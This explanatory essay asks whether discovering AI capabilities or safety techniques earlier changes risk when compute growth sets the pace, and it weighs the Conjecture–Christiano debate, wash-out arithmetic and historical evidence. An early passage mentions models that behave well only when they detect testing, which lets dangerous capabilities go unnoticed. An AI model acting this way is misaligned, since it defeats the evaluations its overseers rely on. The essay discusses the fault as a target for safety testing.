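# Whether the order of AI discoveries matters for safety when compute sets the pace

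## What does it mean for compute to set the pace of AI?

Artificial intelligence improves as developers find better methods and gain more computing power. This computing power, called compute, consists of the chips, data centers and electricity they use to train, test and run AI models. Compute has grown so fast, and progress has followed it so closely, that some researchers think its supply largely determines how quickly AI advances. If they are right, finding a good idea early may only bring forward an advance that would have happened anyway. That raises the question of whether the order of discoveries matters for safety at all.

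The question concerns two kinds of discovery. Some add a capability (something an AI system can do) or raise a system's general ability. Others are safety techniques, which make AI systems less likely to cause harm. These include alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

Suppose that over the next few years researchers will discover a training method that doubles the work each chip can do, and a test that catches a dangerous fault, such as a model behaving well only when it detects that it is being tested. This fault is realistic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected in testing. The method may come two years before the test, or two years after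 it. Chip factories keep to the same schedule either way, so once both discoveries have been made, the chips, the method and the test are the same in both cases.

### The inputs to progress

Besides compute, a new model takes data, researchers and ideas. The data is the text, code, images and worked problems a model learns from. Researchers come up with ideas and test them. These ideas range from new model designs to ways of arranging the calculations so they use less compute.

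These inputs can partly substitute for one another. For example, a developer with a better algorithm can get the same result with less hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sketches this trade-off with curves that join the combinations of hardware and software able to play the board game Go equally well. Ideas and compute also work together. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One of these techniques puts more compute to use by having the model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

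AI companies use their research and development compute for final training runs and for experiments. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. The experiments come first and include doing trial runs at various sizes, generating synthetic data, testing which ideas to use in the final run, and training models that nobody outside the company sees.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from stock-market filings and calculated the cost of final runs mostly from estimates of the compute used for each released model. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million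 and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

These estimates have wide margins of error. A single video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only guess at, accounts for much of MiniMax's higher figure; without that model family, the share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably take a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, all three companies spent most of their research money on things other than the models they released, and much of that money went to finding out what works.

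### What "compute-bound" claims

A shortage of chips would slow down the discovery of new methods as well as training runs, because researchers have to run many candidate methods to learn which ones are good and which still work at scale. The research institute Epoch AI, which also published Denain and Wu's estimates, argued in 2025 that if compute grows more slowly, developers will run fewer or smaller experiments and find new algorithms harder to discover.

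Progress is compute-bound when its speed depends mainly on the available compute, so that extra ideas or researchers add little. If a company doubled its research staff but bought no chips, its researchers would mostly just wait longer to use the same machines.

Ideas still matter if compute sets the pace of AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, and Epoch AI cites it as a case of a "compute-poor" company making up ground through efficiency. Such companies still find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. Nor would progress necessarily stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Josh You points out in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Compute limits how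 much developers gain from an idea, because they need chips to test it and then to use it.

Treating the supply of chips as a schedule is a fair simplification over a few years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a new data center takes one to two years, a major upgrade of a chip factory about two, and a new leading-edge factory four to five. Discovering a better training method therefore cannot add a factory within a few months. Money can shorten some of these waits. For example, xAI finished a data center with over 100,000 chips in 122 days.

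Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Josh You estimates that the total stock of AI computing power about tripled during 2025 and ended the year at the equivalent of some 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

A single company can increase its compute faster than the world as a whole, because it can outbid others for existing chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the global stock. You estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. That leaves them some room to grow faster than the global stock, though he expects the leaders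 could use up that room within a few years.

Researchers disagree about how tightly compute limits research. Writing for Epoch AI in November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development through better software rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and called for experiments to improve the evidence.

### Head start and wash-out

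We can put numbers on the example of the two ideas by assuming that the stock of chips doubles every year, which is slower than the present pace. A crude score for ability is the number of chips, multiplied by two if developers have the training method. In one history they find the method in year 1 and the test in year 3, and in the other they find them in the reverse order.

| Year | Chips | Method first: score | Method first: test in hand? | Test first: score | Test first: test in hand? |
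|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | no | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | no | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | yes | 16 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | yes | 32 | yes |

A head start is how much earlier a discovery comes than it otherwise would have. In the first history, the method has a head start of two years but puts AI only one year ahead. AI reaches a score of 4 in year 1 instead of year 2, and a score of 8 in year 2 instead of year 3. The gain is one year because the method is worth one doubling of the chips, and the chips double every year. In year 3 the second history gets the method too, and AI scores 16 in both histories, so it is no further along than it would have been without the head start.

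If compute grows *g*-fold each year and a method multiplies the yield of compute by *m*, the method brings a given score forward by at most log *m* / log *g* years, or by the length of its head start if that is shorter. At 2.5-fold growth, a method that doubles the yield saves up to about nine months of waiting for chips, and one that multiplies it by ten saves up to about two and a half years. This assumes that the method helps equally at every scale and that its discovery does not affect the supply of chips.

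By year 3 the two histories have the same chips and ideas, but they differ along the way. One difference is timing. When the method comes first, models reach scores of 4 and 8 a year sooner, and any good or harm that models of that ability can do also starts a year sooner.

The safety knowledge available on each of those dates also differs. If the test comes first, developers have it when they build their first models with scores of 4 and 8, but if the method comes first, they have no way to catch the fault at either point. The dates alone don't determine this difference, because in a third history the score could reach 4 in year 1, as in the first, after someone had already found the test.

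The table treats all developers as one, so it doesn't show who holds the idea. Suppose two companies have equal chips and one of them finds the method in year 1. If it publishes, both score 4. If it keeps the method secret, it scores 4 and its rival scores 2 until the rival learns the method. Either way, the world has discovered the same things by the same date. Such secrets tend to leak, and Denain and Wu list some of the ways: publications and rumors, training on data that a leading model generated, studying a model's behavior to work out how its makers built it, or simply learning that something is possible.

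### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers could develop it and no ban would be completely effective. He wrote that people can still affect how fast various technologies develop and "potentially the sequence" in which they arrive. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, a policy he called differential technological development.

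His main examples came from outside AI. In nanotechnology, he wanted defense systems in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive ones. In biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to advance faster than biological weapons. He also counted superintelligence, AI far more able than people, among the technologies worth hurrying. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that having it early would help against other threats.

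In that last argument, as in the one about compute, a discovery is coming anyway, so people can choose only its timing and its place in the sequence. Bostrom later generalized this premise as the *Technological completion conjecture*, which holds that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as research and development continue.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, made differential development a named principle and was warier about speed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists slowing the development of machine superintelligence among the policies that decision-makers may consider. The reading-group notes report a fairly gloomy verdict on faster hardware. Faster chips probably bring machine intelligence sooner, and they let developers reach it by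 brute force with less understanding of what they have built. They may also leave a compute overhang, a stock of compute that better methods could suddenly put to much greater use, giving people less opportunity to respond. This wariness rested on a judgment that the transition to superintelligence is more dangerous than the wait for it.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can be worth having, just as house locks are worth having though they will not stop a determined burglar. Even without an outright ban, public opposition to nuclear power seems to have held back some reactor technology by raising its cost. Nielsen's larger worry is that people often cannot agree on which technologies protect. Many analysts thought the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike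 more likely, although it looked defensive. Bostrom's own list of protective technologies includes work on superintelligence, which few people today would call protective. This is less of a problem for the test in the example, whose purpose is plain, than for a broad field of research with uses nobody has thought of yet.

People may want a dangerous technology to come later for different reasons, which call for different policies. Someone who cares about ordering wants a particular protection to exist first, such as reliable screening of DNA orders before cheap desktop machines can print DNA. It would not matter to them whether the machines arrived in five years or fifty, if the screening were sure to come first.

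Gradual progress is a separate aim. When a technology improves in many small steps, people get early warnings and have time to prepare once they can see roughly what is coming. A third aim is delay itself, which gives laws, institutions and habits more years to develop, along with protections that nobody has yet thought to ask for. Delay is less targeted than ordering, but it does not depend on guessing the right protection in advance.

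In the example, finding the test first achieves the ordering aim but makes progress less gradual. Chips accumulate while the method is missing, and when the method arrives in year 3 the score jumps from 4 to 16 in one year instead of doubling. Finding the test first also delays scores of 4 and 8 by one year each, but does not delay higher scores. As long as compute sets the pace, changing the order of ideas cannot produce a lasting delay. That would require developers to have fewer chips or leave some unused.

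## When would a change of order make no difference?

A change of order would make no difference if we take the supply of chips as given and assume that, with thousands of researchers looking, someone will sooner or later find any idea there is to find. When AI first becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe (the dangerous level), developers would have the chips that factories have made and the ideas that the whole field has found. A researcher who finds one of those ideas today only changes when it is discovered. If she had kept quiet, someone else would have published it a year later, and AI would have reached the dangerous level on the same day.

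The same reasoning applies to safety techniques, which is discouraging. Discovering a test for a dangerous fault two years early doesn't add to the tests everybody would have had by the dangerous level.

In the most persuasive form of the argument, finding a training method early is also beneficial, because it breaks up the leap in ability that a late method would cause and gives people a truer picture of what AI can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued along these lines in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends work on RLHF, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He thought that others would almost certainly have developed the technique by the time it mattered much. He also thought that holding it back would only have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that change would then have been faster and more abrupt once they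 noticed.

### The five conditions

The argument goes through only if all of the following are true.

1. Someone would have found the idea before the dangerous level anyway. If nobody would have, AI approaches that level with an idea it would otherwise have lacked, and gets there sooner.
2. Finding the idea early does not raise spending. If an impressive result persuades investors to buy more chips, the chips remain after the idea's head start has gone, and the supposedly fixed schedule has moved.
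3. Risk does not depend on which safety techniques exist when each capability arrives. If it does, the months in which AI runs ahead of schedule are more dangerous than they would have been, even if the final date stays put.
4. Safety knowledge grows with the calendar and not through contact with capable systems. If researchers learn mainly by studying strong models, they will know more by any given date if strong models come sooner. An early capability then looks better than harmless.
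5. The same developers hold each idea, whichever order the ideas come in. If a different company gets the idea when it comes early, the leader at the dangerous level may be more careless than it would have been, or more careful.

Rediscovery and spending determine whether AI reaches the dangerous level on a different date. The other conditions concern how well prepared people are on that date and which developer gets there first. A change of order can therefore do harm even if the head start it gave disappears completely.

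### A dangerous level due in month 60

Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach the dangerous level in month 60, and someone finds an idea today that is worth 12 months. AI immediately becomes as capable as it would otherwise have been a year from now. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, such an idea would have to make each chip do 2.5 times as much useful work.

Suppose an idea puts AI a year ahead of a forecast in which it reaches the dangerous level in month 60. If another researcher would have found the idea in month 30, the forecast already includes it, and the lead ends that month, when AI without the early discovery would have caught up. AI reaches the dangerous level in month 60 either way, so the wash-out is full. If nobody else would have found the idea before month 60, AI keeps the whole year's lead and reaches the dangerous level in month 48. Reaching it in month 54 would be a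 half wash-out. That could happen if others would soon have found the idea too, but excitement over the early discovery permanently put the chip supply six months ahead.

| Wash-out | Dangerous level arrives | Early months lost | Later months gained | Early discovery helps safety work if a later month is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Month 60 | 12 | 12 | more than 1 early month |
| Half | Month 54 | 12 | 6 | more than 2 early months |
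| None | Month 48 | 12 | 0 | (it never helps) |

The gains and losses in the table come from the leap. An idea worth 12 months makes AI skip a year of gradual progress whenever it arrives. If it is found today, AI skips the coming year, when systems are still fairly weak. If it is found in month 30, AI skips a year of progress among much stronger systems. Early discovery therefore removes a year of safety work at the weak stage and adds some at the stronger stage: a year with full wash-out, but only six months with half wash-out.

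Let *f* be the share of the head start that disappears, and let *w* be the value of a later month of safety work, measured in early months. Finding the idea early is then worth 12 × (*f* × *w* − 1) early months of safety work, so it is a gain when *w* is greater than 1/*f*. This formula leaves out any harm that models do along the way and any differences between developers.

### Conjecture against Christiano

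In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two groups worried about AI catastrophe debated these quantities in public. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the London alignment company Conjecture, argued that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI above 10% should regard speeding up public progress as obviously bad and accept exceptions only when the case for them is overwhelming.

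Conjecture disputed the argument that work on capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same. It said that research is not an efficient market, because few people worked at the cutting edge, commercial pressure on them had been weak before ChatGPT, and an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others. It added that small accelerations would accumulate if every alignment researcher excused them this way.

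The other argument was that developers should draw out whatever existing systems can do, to avoid surprises later. Conjecture saw no clear line between this and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Conjecture said that for a few years the technique was known mainly to a small circle around *AI Dungeon*, a text game built on a language model, and that its slow spread held back progress drastically.

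Christiano disputed this history. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, published later in 2023, he wrote that people came up with the trick independently several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI staff, he wrote, had discussed it even before training the model. He said the trick spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick did not yet work very well. In his view, keeping it quiet had almost no effect on the pace of AI, except perhaps by delaying investment.

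Conjecture was right that the trick would matter, given the gains that Bengio and colleagues describe. But it was discovered independently several times within two months, which is good evidence that the rediscovery condition holds, at least for ideas that become easy to find once a large enough model exists. Conjecture also thought Christiano overstated how inevitable the whole approach of scaling up large general models was.

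Christiano's main claim was that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he guessed that making AI look a year better today would bring the end date forward by only half a year. Increasing investment, improving chips, training new researchers and building products all take time, and impressive AI can speed these up, but by less than a year. If the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, he wrote, it breaks even when a later year is worth twice as much as a year now. This is the half wash-out row of the table.

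He gave no calculation for the 0.5, and in the later post he said he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. That range allows nearly any verdict on the trade. At 0.9, the trade is worthwhile if a later month is worth more than about 1.1 early months, and at 0 it is never worthwhile.

Christiano's estimates of the time that early progress gives back must average zero across all inputs to AI, because if every input arrived a day sooner, the dangerous level would arrive exactly a day sooner. He thought that all software progress probably gives some time back, and that neglected areas give back the most because others would rush into them later. More and better compute must then have the opposite effect. He put its figure "well below 0", meaning that a day's progress in chips brings the dangerous level forward by more than a day. His estimate for an idea therefore depends on the idea not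 leading to many more chips.

### Does an early jump grow?

Conjecture illustrated its fear with a graph of two exponential curves, one of which gets a small lift early on and reaches deadly AI years before the other. Conjecture called this the effect of compounding.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the lift in the graph was large, equal to the progress everyone else together would make in a third or a half of the time left before catastrophe. Achieving it would take a discovery on the scale of training a model as good as GPT-3 with the compute used for GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor. He also argued that if capability grows in proportion to its present level, compounding doesn't increase the time an early jump saves, which stays equal to the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

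Conjecture answered with an example in which a discovery today brings in $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and is far larger ten years later. It would be about $12.4 billion by then. But if total investment was already $10 billion and grows at the same rate, the discovery raises it to $12 billion, which it would have reached a year later anyway. After ten years the total is $74.3 billion instead of $61.9 billion, and without the discovery it would have reached $74.3 billion one year after that. The discovery still puts investment only one year ahead, even though the gap in dollars has grown sixfold.

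Shah's point extends beyond exponential growth. It holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, even on a curve that steepens faster than an exponential, where another commenter suggested Conjecture's claim might hold. Getting from one level to another then takes the same time whenever the field does it, so a jump between those levels saves exactly that time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, an early doubling saves more months than a late one, but only because early doublings take longer.

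An idea can therefore bring the dangerous level forward by more than its own worth only if it changes something besides the level of capability. For example, it could attract additional money or people, or open a line of research that leads to further ideas. It saves less than its worth if some inputs arrive on a fixed schedule, as chip factories partly do. Conjecture argued that chain-of-thought prompting made models more impressive and so attracted investment sooner. This is a much better argument than the graph because it depends on how investors behave.

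The commenter who suggested the steeper curve also described a case where early progress would be clearly safe. A hypothetical button would instantly produce half of all the remaining capabilities research, then stop such research for half of the remaining time before letting it resume exactly as it would have gone. People would get years to study stronger systems without shortening the overall timeline. A real discovery would work like the button only if it led nobody to spend more, gave nobody new insights through its use, and was not the last thing developers needed to build highly capable AI. The commenter doubted that anyone could be sure of this in practice.

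### What a later year is worth

Christiano valued later time more for several reasons. Money and effort for safety grow as the danger becomes more immediate. Researchers can later study failures in the laboratory, in systems that resemble the ones they worry about. He thought most of the safety community's work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. Governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. By mid-2023 he thought an extra day for policy was worth much more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

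He applied this to the past as well. Had someone built GPT-3 in 2010, he guessed, AI would have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to about five years, in line with his guess of a half. Getting from GPT-3 to that level would have taken about eight years instead of three, because developers would already have used up the easy improvements and been paying for expensive training runs, so further scaling would have been slower.

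Christiano thought faster progress turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. Before then, few people could do useful safety work, so losing some of that time mattered little. Afterwards, researchers had relevant systems to study and society was starting to respond, so time became more valuable. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it at GPT-2, released in 2019, or at whatever event made scaling up language models the dominant approach. Christiano was unsure of his date. He thought he might well conclude in hindsight that safety work in 2023 had achieved so little that faster progress that year had helped.

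The opposite view is that some safety work cannot wait. In *A note about differential technological development*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that alignment needs a good deal of serial labor, in which each stage has to wait for the one before. He expects only a handful of years between the first rough general AI and the end. If the field has to rethink its approach three times, adding people will not make that fit into five years. On this view an early month is worth about as much as a later one, and in the half wash-out case the world loses six months. Christiano replied that Soares had offered no real evidence that safety work is serial while capabilities work is not, though neither of them measured this.

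Early discovery brings large benefits only if the head start is long and yet sure not to change when AI reaches the dangerous level, and those two conditions rarely hold together. The months that safety researchers gain come around the time when someone else would have found the idea. If that is three months from now, finding the idea early almost certainly won't change when AI reaches the dangerous level, but the months gained come only slightly later than the present and so are hardly more valuable. If it is five years from now, the months gained may be worth far more, but others might not have found the idea before the dangerous level at all, so finding it now could bring that level forward.

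### Evidence from other technologies

In the 2023 discussion, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, described two simple pictures of progress.

In one model, the technology follows an underlying trend that depends only on the date, and each advance lands somewhere near the trend line. A big advance today then doesn't help predict where the technology will be in ten years, because the trend will have caught up with it, which is full wash-out. In the other model, there is no such line. Advances come at random times, and each improves the technology by a random proportion. A big advance is then a lasting gain, so the technology reaches any future level sooner.

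If a trend guides progress, as in Christiano's picture, a large advance should be followed by a lull while the trend catches up. If advances simply accumulate, progress should continue at its usual rate. In data on AI and other technologies, the AI Impacts researcher found no sign that a large advance affected the later rate of proportional progress, which counts against Christiano's picture. But the work was unpublished and preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and most of its trends were roughly exponential and showed no sign of slowing. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right. A third picture, in which progress slows as a limited stock of possible advances runs low, seemed closer to reality, but the group had not tested it.

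AI Impacts had published a larger collection of jumps three years earlier in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which covered 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of them, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a sudden jump. After researchers found the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987, for example, record temperatures kept climbing quickly. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

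The collection also has cases that look like complete wash-out. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for almost four thousand years. In both cases the builders had gone far beyond demand or the methods available to others. The superconductor, by contrast, gave others a family of similar materials to search.

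Grace called the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needed checking, and the researchers had picked many of the trends because they expected jumps. The two AI trends they studied, for chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps. So the history supports a rough distinction better than any single number: an isolated feat makes no lasting difference, while an idea that gives other people something new to explore may make one. A better method for training models could be of either kind, and its discoverer may not know which.

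A change of order might make no difference if a technology catches up after an idea comes late. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for technologies that grew rapidly after something external had held them back while their main input kept improving. The closest case was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 with the Second World War while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Serious progress resumed in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. The record then rose very fast for two years but still fell short of the old trend. AI Impacts concluded that people should not assume by default that AI would catch up after a pause.

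The rarity of catch-up is weaker evidence about the order of ideas than about bans. AI Impacts thought catch-up was rare because governments seldom lift bans completely, and because investors and talented people move elsewhere. Neither reason applies to an idea that simply arrives late. Optical cables, a case AI Impacts set aside, are closer to the question here. Their capacity fell behind its trend because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. When engineers had all three, capacity shot up to the old trend line and stayed on it for another decade, so the delay had no lasting effect.

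AI Impacts gave another reason, which does apply here. Catching up requires computing hardware to keep improving in the meantime, and AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced processors. If AI looked less impressive for longer, chipmakers would probably sell and develop fewer chips.

### Delays to AI itself

Estimates of how much a delay matters also suggest how much a head start would matter. Anthropic, a frontier developer, postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, but continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's median estimate was that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so about 94% of it made no difference to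 the timing. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly larger.

Delays that recur do not fade like this. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if developers kept this up while AI took over more and more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

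These results come from a single family of models, in which AI speeds up its own development, so they do not test a world where compute alone sets the pace. The delay from postponing a training run is also easy to make up, because researchers go on experimenting and, as Denain and Wu found, final training runs take only a small part of research compute. Still, the contrast supports Conjecture's point that a habit of publishing every early discovery may have a lasting effect even if the effect of a single researcher's discovery fades, because each new discovery arrives before the effect of the last has faded.

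A delay that hardly moves the date can still change which company leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between companies, while Lifland was considering how far it would move the date, so both can be right.

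### Spending since 2023

The condition about spending has had the clearest test since Conjecture and Christiano argued, and small changes in spending can make a large difference. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year and the dangerous level needs 32 times today's stock, which would take 60 months. If an exciting discovery raises growth to 2.5-fold a year and keeps it there, developers reach that level in about 45 months, 15 months early, even if the idea itself ends up making no difference. A single extra purchase of 25% more chips, followed by a return to the old growth rate, brings the date forward by only about four months.

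In mid-2023 Christiano expected that more excitement about AI would do little to speed up progress. He wrote that the people keenest to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that they were short of compute, money and trained scientists. Buying every available chip would give companies a quick boost, but the next boost would have to wait until TSMC, the main manufacturer, made more chips, and the one after that would have to wait for new factories.

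Chip sales have grown rapidly since 2024, which shows that supply had a lot of room to grow. Manufacturers raised output to meet demand, so chip supply over these years depended partly on how impressive AI looked.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT set off the boom in AI, but doesn't prove it. EconoFact, an economic policy explainer site, dates the surge in AI use to the arrival of easy-to-use chatbots in November 2022. A commenter on Christiano's post about RLHF guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The commenter gave RLHF most of the credit. The guess came within months of the release, and nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. A rival chatbot might have set off the same boom a year later, in which case much of the extra spending would have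 happened anyway.

Cheaper AI could raise spending too, even if it impresses nobody. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* draws on the history of computers. Between 1945 and 2006 the real cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold, yet spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP by 2000. People found so many new uses for cheap computation that they spent more on it in total. That share later stopped rising, so cheaper computation does not always have this effect.

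The investment boom makes it hard to argue that an early discovery doesn't affect spending, at least when the public can see its results or it makes AI much cheaper to use. For such discoveries, Christiano's estimate of one half looks optimistic, since by his own accounting extra compute loses more than a day for each day gained. An obscure improvement that only saves a developer some computation is less likely to have influenced investors.

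How far the condition fails also depends on how far away the dangerous level is. Over the next year or two, a new idea cannot add many chips, because chip factories take years to upgrade or build. Over five years, investors could fund a new factory because of the idea, and it could open in time to matter. The effect could be larger if spending were about to fall. EconoFact points out that earlier waves of technology went through busts before becoming foundational. A striking discovery during a bust could keep investors from canceling factories they had already planned.

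## Does compute fix the order of discoveries as well as their pace?

Compute may fix the order of discoveries as well as their pace, because some ideas may be useless until developers have enough of it. Suppose the training method in the example of the two ideas works only on eight or more units of chips, which the factories supply in year 3. A researcher who thinks of it in year 1 gets no benefit from it until then, and AI scores 16 in year 3, just as it would have if she had thought of it that year. If most important ideas are like this, the growth of compute determines when each one takes effect, and people have little choice about the order.

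### Ideas that pay off only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements in language model training into compute-independent and compute-dependent ideas. Compute-independent ideas make small and large models more efficient by a similar amount, while compute-dependent ideas help only at large scale and do little for small models or even make them worse. Josephson, a member of the team, presented the study on Epoch AI's site in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) as evidence about how fast AI could improve itself.

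The team reviewed published results and then tested five ideas on reduced versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every version for 50,000 steps and recorded when it reached the unmodified model's final prediction error. An idea that halved the steps needed, and so the compute, had a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A gain below 1 means the idea made training less efficient. Several of the ideas concern attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the words before it.

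| Idea | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters | Estimate from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes how far apart words are | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| FlashAttention | Rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster |
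| All three of the above | | 3.48 | 1.80 | |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less data for attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1, but up to 12 times faster at producing text |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 | 4.8 to 7 |

Layer normalization and rotary embedding helped both the smaller and the larger model. Multi-query and sparse attention hurt the smaller model but had almost no net effect on the larger one, so a researcher who had only the smaller model would have rejected both. FlashAttention left the number of calculations unchanged but cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

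These experiments support only part of the distinction. Neither model was large enough for the compute-dependent ideas to help, so the evidence that they help larger models comes from earlier papers. The combined gain from the compute-independent ideas fell from 3.5 to 1.8 as the model grew, although these ideas should help about equally at any scale.

The biggest gains in the literature come from compute-dependent ideas. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a gain equivalent to 20 to 50 times the compute. For mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each word, they put the figure at 7 to 11, though they could not test it. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent ideas account for about 99% of the total gain. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a 20- to 50-fold gain is equivalent to three to four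 years of growth, and the 3.5-fold gain from the small experiment to about 16 months.

Josephson's real-world example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) on the model's final training run. Meta used about 31 million, on better chips, for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Josephson credits DeepSeek's algorithms, chiefly mixture of experts, a compressed form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, the most important of which work best at scale. He concludes that better algorithms can keep AI advancing on limited hardware, but that export controls on chips still slow a country down because its researchers need large machines to find and check the biggest improvements.

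The eleven-fold gap only loosely measures how much the algorithms contributed. The two companies used different data and chips, some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and final runs are a small part of research compute, as Denain and Wu found. Meta's design choice is better evidence about the order of ideas. Meta had far more chips and could have used mixture of experts, which researchers had applied to language models years before, but it kept to a conventional design, so compute did not determine the choice.

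Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objected that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He noted that algorithms have kept improving at the same rate even though the world can do fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that leading companies now call an experiment small when it runs on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than independent researchers can get. Even so, if a few hundred chips are enough to recognize a compute-dependent idea, a leading company can find it well before it has enough compute to use it fully.

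### How much compute discoveries have needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) added up the compute used in the experiments behind 36 pre-training improvements in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been developed on eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they only reorganize the same arithmetic, though testing them can take many chips at once.

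Among the ideas that did need substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as chip sales have grown since 2024. If the trend continues, a typical idea in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so his totals leave out failed attempts, later checks at larger scale, and everything that closed companies don't publish. Those omissions could be large.

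The transformer, the most valuable compute-dependent idea so far, is on his list, but its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. Rotary position embedding also took little compute to test and helps even tiny models, yet nobody published it until 2021, four years after the transformer, and a shortage of chips cannot explain that delay.

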